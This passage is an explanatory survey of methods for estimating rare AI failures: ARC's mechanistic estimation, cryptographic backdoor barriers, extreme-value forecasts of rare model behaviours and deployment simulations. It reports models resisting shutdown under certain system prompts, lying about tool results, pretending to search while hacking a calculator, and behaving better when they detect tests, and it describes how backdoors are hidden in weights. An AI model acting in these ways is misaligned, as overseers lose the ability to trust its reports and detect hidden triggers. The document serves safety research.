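Wu and colleagues also used their estimates for training, adjusting a network's weights to lower its estimated loss instead of the measured loss used in ordinary training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are only reliable for random networks. The eventual aim is to use training to lower the estimated probability of a dangerous event that never appears in the training data. Such training would favour networks for which the estimate is wrongly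 low, so the estimator would have to remain accurate as training changes the weights.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training. ARC thinks this is possible because of a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle.

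ARC's *Competing with sampling* states the principle for a network $M_\theta(c,x)$ with weights $\theta$, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. For every network design, there should be an estimator $G$ that matches the accuracy of sampling in about the same amount of time. Besides the weights, $G$ receives an "explanation" $\pi$, which describes the network's structure and is at most proportional in length to the list of weights. Within the time needed for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, $G$ should achieve

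$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The context keeps the explanation from simply containing the answer, as it could if the only task were to estimate one number. Because there are many possible contexts, the explanation has to describe something about how the network works. It doesn't have to make sense to people, since only an algorithm will use it.

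The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. ARC illustrates this with the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$. Score a number $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers, and their scores add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an average of zero and treats the scores as independent still estimates zero for every unchecked number, so its estimate of the average is $40/2^{30}$, or about $4\times10^{-8}$. It could take account of a real tendency towards even numbers of factors only if the explanation gave a reason for that tendency.

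The principle rests on the intuition that a pattern too strong to be a coincidence must have a structural cause, and that an algorithm that uses this cause should do at least as well as one that relies on random sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives mechanistic methods for several other random problems, including the intersection of random half-spaces, the number of solutions of random logic formulas, and a quantity called the permanent for random matrices.

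Even if the principle is true, it doesn't guarantee useful estimates of rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that always guessing zero has a tiny squared error when the event is very rare. For a probability $p$, the squared error of that guess is $p^2$, compared with about $p/N$ for $N$ samples. If $p=10^{-12}$, guessing zero beats sampling until $N$ reaches a trillion. An estimator could therefore match sampling at every feasible number of samples without distinguishing a dangerous model from a safe one. ARC acknowledges that the principle only requires matching sampling, but expects that a method that did this for every network would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

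### From random networks to trained ones

Cumulant propagation relies on higher-order cumulants being small. They tend to be small in a wide random network, but training can make a few of them large and important. Suppose 20 neurons each output $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and a 21st outputs the product of the other 20. Any 20 of the 21 are independent, so all joint cumulants of 20 or fewer different neurons are zero. A method that tracks only those cumulants would give $+1$ and $-1$ equal probability for the product of all 21 outputs, but that product is always $+1$.

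ARC gives an example of another problem with any method that models one layer at a time. Suppose the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$ and passes on both $x$ and the result. The second layer calculates $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, but if $h$ is too complicated for the method to analyse, it will treat the two results as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% probability that the output is 1. ARC concludes that a good method must consider all the layers together.

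Wu and colleagues propose dividing the weights into a structured part, which training has selected because it lowers the loss, and a random part. An explanation would describe the structured part, and something like cumulant propagation would handle the random part. For a trained network, the explanation might identify which higher-order cumulants to track. Nobody has shown how to make this division for a realistic network. ARC has reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer.

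ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, shows how difficult the problem is at a small scale. In the family that ARC has studied most, each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and then has to give the position of the second largest.

The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 weights and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs, and ARC could calculate that rate from the weights. The network's output is the sign of an expression $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with different coefficients in each of six regions of the plane. In four of the regions, the sign is always correct. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ should be equal but differ by about 1 part in $2^{11}$, so the network's boundary is slightly tilted from the correct line $x_0=x_1$. The share of inputs between the two lines is

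$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. It is a small but complete example of calculating a trained network's error rate from its weights.

The same approach quickly becomes difficult as the list gets longer, because the number of regions grows exponentially with its length. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC considers this network more or less understood.

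A third network has 432 weights and takes ten numbers as input. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the errors from approximating them add up. Despite substantial effort, ARC still can't estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Accuracy should be easy to estimate here, because the network is right 95.3% of the time and 10,000 samples measure that to within about 0.2 percentage points.

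Hilton said in 2025 that the matching sampling principle had not been demonstrated in realistic transformers. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, methods based on a network's activity had done worse than importance sampling. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes the organization's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, and Christiano gives this less than even odds. Christiano puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%.

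Another gap is the distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues used Gaussian inputs, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts that people send to a chatbot. ARC argues that developers can learn this distribution from samples, because nothing has optimized the outside world to mislead them. They would then use mechanistic analysis only on the model. ARC has spent little time on this problem. The frequency of very unusual prompts would be hard to learn from samples, for the same reasons that the frequency of rare outputs is.

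### Complexity barriers

Unless P equals NP, there is also no fast algorithm that can estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour with a small relative error for every model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies every clause of a logic formula, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". Deciding whether any such input exists is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-hard. An estimator with a small relative error would solve it, because it would have to distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny positive one.

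ARC argues that an estimate can be reasonable without being accurate in this sense. If each clause involves three different variables, a random input satisfies it with probability $7/8$. For a random formula with $m$ clauses, the average probability of satisfying all of them is exactly

$$\Big(\frac78\Big)^m .$$

With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the estimate is about $1.6\times10^{-35}$. Multiplying by the $2^{100}$ possible inputs gives an average of only 0.00002 satisfying inputs per formula, so the true probability for nearly every formula is zero. The estimate is reasonable for someone who knows only that the formula is random, but it is an average over many formulas.

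That becomes a serious problem if training selected the formula. ARC itself says that an estimate that treats a trained network as a random one would be terrible. But training produced the network with a limited amount of computation, so ARC hopes that a parallel process using the same information might be able to build the explanation with a similar amount.

### Triggers that cryptography hides

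An attacker could make the explanation impossible to find afterwards. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how someone who trains a model for a client can hide a backdoor in it. In the paper's first method, the model checks each input for a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce, so testing will not find an input that activates the backdoor. But the model has to contain the signature check, and an analyst who can read the weights might notice it. ARC's approach should therefore have an advantage over testing in cases like this.

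Their second method removes that advantage for certain simple models. The attacker draws the model's random features from a distribution that looks Gaussian but contains a secret direction. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights and the training data. An efficient estimator must therefore give practically the same answers for both models, unless it receives extra information about the secret.

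Indistinguishability obfuscation is a still more general barrier. It scrambles a program so that someone reading the code learns nothing useful beyond what the program does. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible, and that in the worst case it would defeat any analysis of finished weights.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). None of these barriers depends on that hypothesis:

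| Barrier | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No fast estimator is accurate for every function | P is not equal to NP |
| Testing can't find a trigger that needs a signature | Forging digital signatures is infeasible, which one-way functions make possible |
| Weights don't reveal a backdoor in a model with random features | Continuous learning with errors, a problem related to lattices, is hard |
| Weights don't reveal a backdoor in a simple random ReLU network | Sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a hidden direction in noisy data, is hard |
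| Obfuscated weights reveal only what the model does | Several cryptographic problems are hard even for attacks that take longer than polynomial time |

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). As the title indicates, the algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where $o(n)$ is anything that grows more slowly than $n$. That can still be far more than polynomial time, so the result doesn't contradict the first four assumptions. The obfuscation assumption comes closest to being contradicted, since the known constructions assume that certain problems resist attacks taking $2^{n^c}$ steps for some small constant $c$, but it is still compatible with a $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm for 3-SAT. For example, an algorithm that took $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, yet at $n=10{,}000$ it would need about $2^{750}$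 steps, compared with $2^{100}$ for an attack with $c=1/2$.

ARC's response to hidden triggers is to watch training and record structure as it appears, before anything can obscure it. This might work for a developer who trains a model from the start, but not for a company that receives finished weights from someone else. Even observing the training steps may not be enough. In the second method of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker follows the prescribed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, so the observer would also have to verify where those numbers came from.

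## Can small tests forecast rare failures in large deployments?

When a failure is too rare to sample and nobody can calculate its probability from the weights, a developer can still extrapolate from test queries. The developer measures how close each query comes to causing the failure, then uses the closest few to estimate how close the worst of a much larger number of queries would come. Engineers estimate the height of a 1,000-year flood from a century of records in much the same way. Both methods use extreme value theory, the statistical theory of the largest values in a sample.

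### The three limiting forms

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the largest of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum converges as $n$ grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, the limit has one of three forms.

| Form | Typical tail | Example | Value that one draw in 1,000 exceeds | Value that one in a million exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
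| Weibull | Ends at a finite limit | A random number between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Gumbel | Falls faster than any power | An exponential waiting time with a mean of one minute | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Fréchet | Falls as a power | A loss that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ | 32 | 1,000 |

The same theory describes how far values go beyond a high threshold. As *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) sets out, the excess $y$ approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

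$$\Pr(\text{excess}>y)=\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A negative $\xi$ corresponds to the Weibull form and a positive $\xi$ to the Fréchet form. At $\xi=0$, the Gumbel case, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

A fit to the few largest values can predict rare extremes better than a fit to all the data. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 exponential waiting times with a mean of one minute, and wants to know the wait that only one in 100,000 exceeds. A bell curve with the correct mean and standard deviation gives 5.3 minutes, but the true answer is 11.5. More data wouldn't help, because the mean and standard deviation were already right. If the analyst instead plots the logarithm of the share of waits longer than $x$ against $x$, the longest waits lie close to a straight line, and extending it gives about 11.5 minutes. This estimate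 is noisy, because only a handful of points determine the line.

### From near misses to a forecast

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models. They start from a query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries can both draw a harmless answer in testing even if their elicitation probabilities are one in a hundred and one in a billion, so an ordinary test record doesn't distinguish them.

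Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. If the largest scores follow the Gumbel form, then for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b ,$$

with a negative slope $a$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test.

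Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, and $p_n$ the corresponding elicitation probability. Then $S(\psi_n)=1/n$, so $-\ln n=a\psi_n+b$ and

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad -\ln p_n=e^{-\psi_n}=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

(The paper's formula has $-b$ instead of $+b$, apparently by mistake.) Because $a$ is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor.

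For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line puts the top 1% of queries above an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% above $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies the size of the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%. In the formula, $a\approx-5.68$ and $b\approx-19.5$. With the printed sign, the forecast would be 99.6%.

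Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. The forecast is $p_n$.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.4 billion would draw a harmful answer more than half of the time.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of $n$ queries once, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

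The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. The table continues the example, counting only the most dangerous 1% of queries.

| Number of queries | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 73% |

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main experiments, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with one particular harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the network. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

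For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for $-\ln p$. This forecast depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the scores, so it directly tests extrapolation from typical behaviour. The table gives average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
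|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The gap in accuracy is widest for behaviour frequency, where the log-normal forecasts were off by a factor of about 4,500 and the tail forecasts by a factor of about six. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the tail method's average error for worst-query risk by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal method. With 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000, the two methods did about equally well, so the tail method's advantage depends on a test large enough to sample the tail.

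An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all settings. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method is usually fairly accurate but occasionally very wrong, and it gives no estimate of its uncertainty.

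A specific sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of three for the assumption that no deployment query will be worse than the worst test query. But the deployments had at most 10,000 queries. Angell and colleagues report that extreme value theory, applied to their importance-sampling estimates, accurately predicts worst-case harm on unseen queries.

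The method also worked without an attacker. Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a model, and tested whether any would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as resisting a shutdown. The method's forecasts of how many prompts would do so were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the log-normal method. The test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

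### What the straight line assumes

The whole forecast depends on a slope estimated from ten points, and even an efficient estimate would have a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%. In the worked example, an error of that size in either direction would move the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 0.5% or 4%. The forecast's error grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and think that going further would require "only slightly more extrapolation". But a billion queries a day is six orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000.

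The line also depends on assuming the Gumbel form. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy to scaling laws, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of training effort rises. They liken searching through more queries to doing more optimization. This analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel form, but it doesn't prove the form is right.

The shape $\xi$ would be hard to estimate from the data. With ten values above a threshold, its standard error is about 0.3. If the threshold marks the top 1%, the value exceeded by one query in 100,000 is $2.9\sigma$ above the threshold for $\xi=-0.3$, $6.9\sigma$ for $\xi=0$ and $23\sigma$ for $\xi=0.3$. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* warns that such fits easily produce false positives, and proposes checking how well the curve fits and whether the estimated shape stays stable when the threshold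 changes.

No choice of shape helps if the dangerous queries differ in kind from the tested ones. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores carry no information about the trick. A deployment of 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

All these calculations also require that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments met this condition because Jones and colleagues divided one pool of queries into test and deployment sets. Real users learn which prompts work and share them, and even a modest shift in inputs can make a rare behaviour far more common. The formula for aggregate risk further assumes that the model's answers are independent given the queries, which is not true when agents copy one another.

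Developers might be able to improve forecasts by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that extreme-value forecasts of its tail risk become more accurate. This training can only improve predictability on the tasks it covers, so developers would still need to check the forecasts on other tasks.

### Forecasts checked against real traffic

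Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison of forecasts with real traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used a simpler method that doesn't extrapolate into the tail. They took real ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model, removed the last answer and had the next model write a new one. An AI grader counted how often the new answers fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, then did the same for real traffic after the release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

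The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were generally good. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and actual rates was 0.91, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7.

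A forecast that assumed no change from the previous model's rate was much harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than this forecast did in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
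|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking (using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search) was 21 times too low. The forecast for extremism amounts to two or three cases in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, so chance alone could change it a great deal.

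These forecasts were not made entirely in advance, because Williams and colleagues improved their simulation after GPT-5.4 came out. They did finalise the revised forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Failures that the grader cannot detect are missing from both the forecasts and the measured outcomes.

In the same study, users' prompts did not change enough between GPT-5.4 and its predecessor to spoil the forecasts. To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic as well as on its predecessor's. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as tools that responded differently. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues caution that a model with major new abilities could bring a much larger change in users' prompts.

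Using real conversations also makes tests harder for a model to recognize. GPT-5.2, acting as a detector, classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Recognizable tests are a serious problem for extrapolation from artificial queries. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, all of its elicitation probabilities could be too low, and the line through the ten highest would give the wrong forecast.

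But OpenAI doesn't expect simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest adding a form of importance sampling in future versions. Combining simulated conversations with a fit to the highest elicitation probabilities would be another way to estimate the rates of rarer behaviours.

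OpenAI now publishes such forecasts when it releases a model, though its record of checking them is uneven. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a median error of only 1.2 when the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates. But OpenAI said it could not fairly validate its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since then.

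For coding agents, the simulation needs a second model to imitate the responses of software tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor. This result is useful for comparing models, but a kind of failure that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur once in 18,000 tasks.

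### How often and how bad

A forecast of how often a model fails leaves out the damage that each failure does. If $F$ is the event of a failure and $Y$ the damage, then for any positive amount $y$

$$\Pr(Y>y)=\Pr(F)\,\Pr(Y>y\mid F),$$

and the second factor can have a heavy tail of its own. Suppose two systems each fail 1,000 times a year, with an average damage of \$1 million per failure. In the first, damage follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that any failure in a year costs more than \$100 million is below 1 in $10^{40}$. In the second, the probability that damage exceeds $y$ falls as $1/y^{1.5}$, and the same chance is about 17.5%. The failure rate and the average damage are identical, so neither number would tell a developer which system is the dangerous one.

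Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes one way in which such a tail could arise. In this toy model, a fluctuating quantity $\alpha$, such as the intensity of attacks on a system, does no harm until it crosses a threshold $\alpha_c$. The system then jumps to a harmful state, and the damage grows as a power of the distance beyond the threshold. If $Y=c(\alpha-\alpha_c)^q$, then

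$$\Pr(Y>y)=\Pr\!\Big(\alpha>\alpha_c+(y/c)^{1/q}\Big).$$

If the probability of a large $\alpha$ falls as $1/\alpha^k$, the probability of large damage falls as $1/y^{k/q}$. With $k=3$ and $q=2$, the power is 1.5, as in the second system. If $\alpha$ has an exponential tail instead, the tail of the damage falls faster than any power, so crossing a threshold does not by itself produce heavy-tailed damage.

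Perrier also argues that the probability of extreme damage becomes almost the same as the probability of crossing the threshold. That would require damage to grow without limit close to the threshold. Under the formula above, greater damage requires going further past the threshold, which is less likely. Perrier has no data from AI systems, so we can't use the model to estimate how heavy the tail of real damage is.

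Some tests now grade the severity of failures as well as counting them. In the simulation for GPT-5.5's coding agents, OpenAI graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases, and level 4 never occurred. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that severity exceeds any chosen threshold, using multilevel splitting on prompts with severity as the score. On ten open models and two commercial ones, the method could produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations.

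Eshra and colleagues measured severity by the length of an answer and by how much it repeated itself, both of which waste computing power. Their prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, so they advise against reading the results as rates in real use. A program can measure the length of an answer immediately, but the damage from a dangerous answer depends on what people or other systems do with it afterwards.
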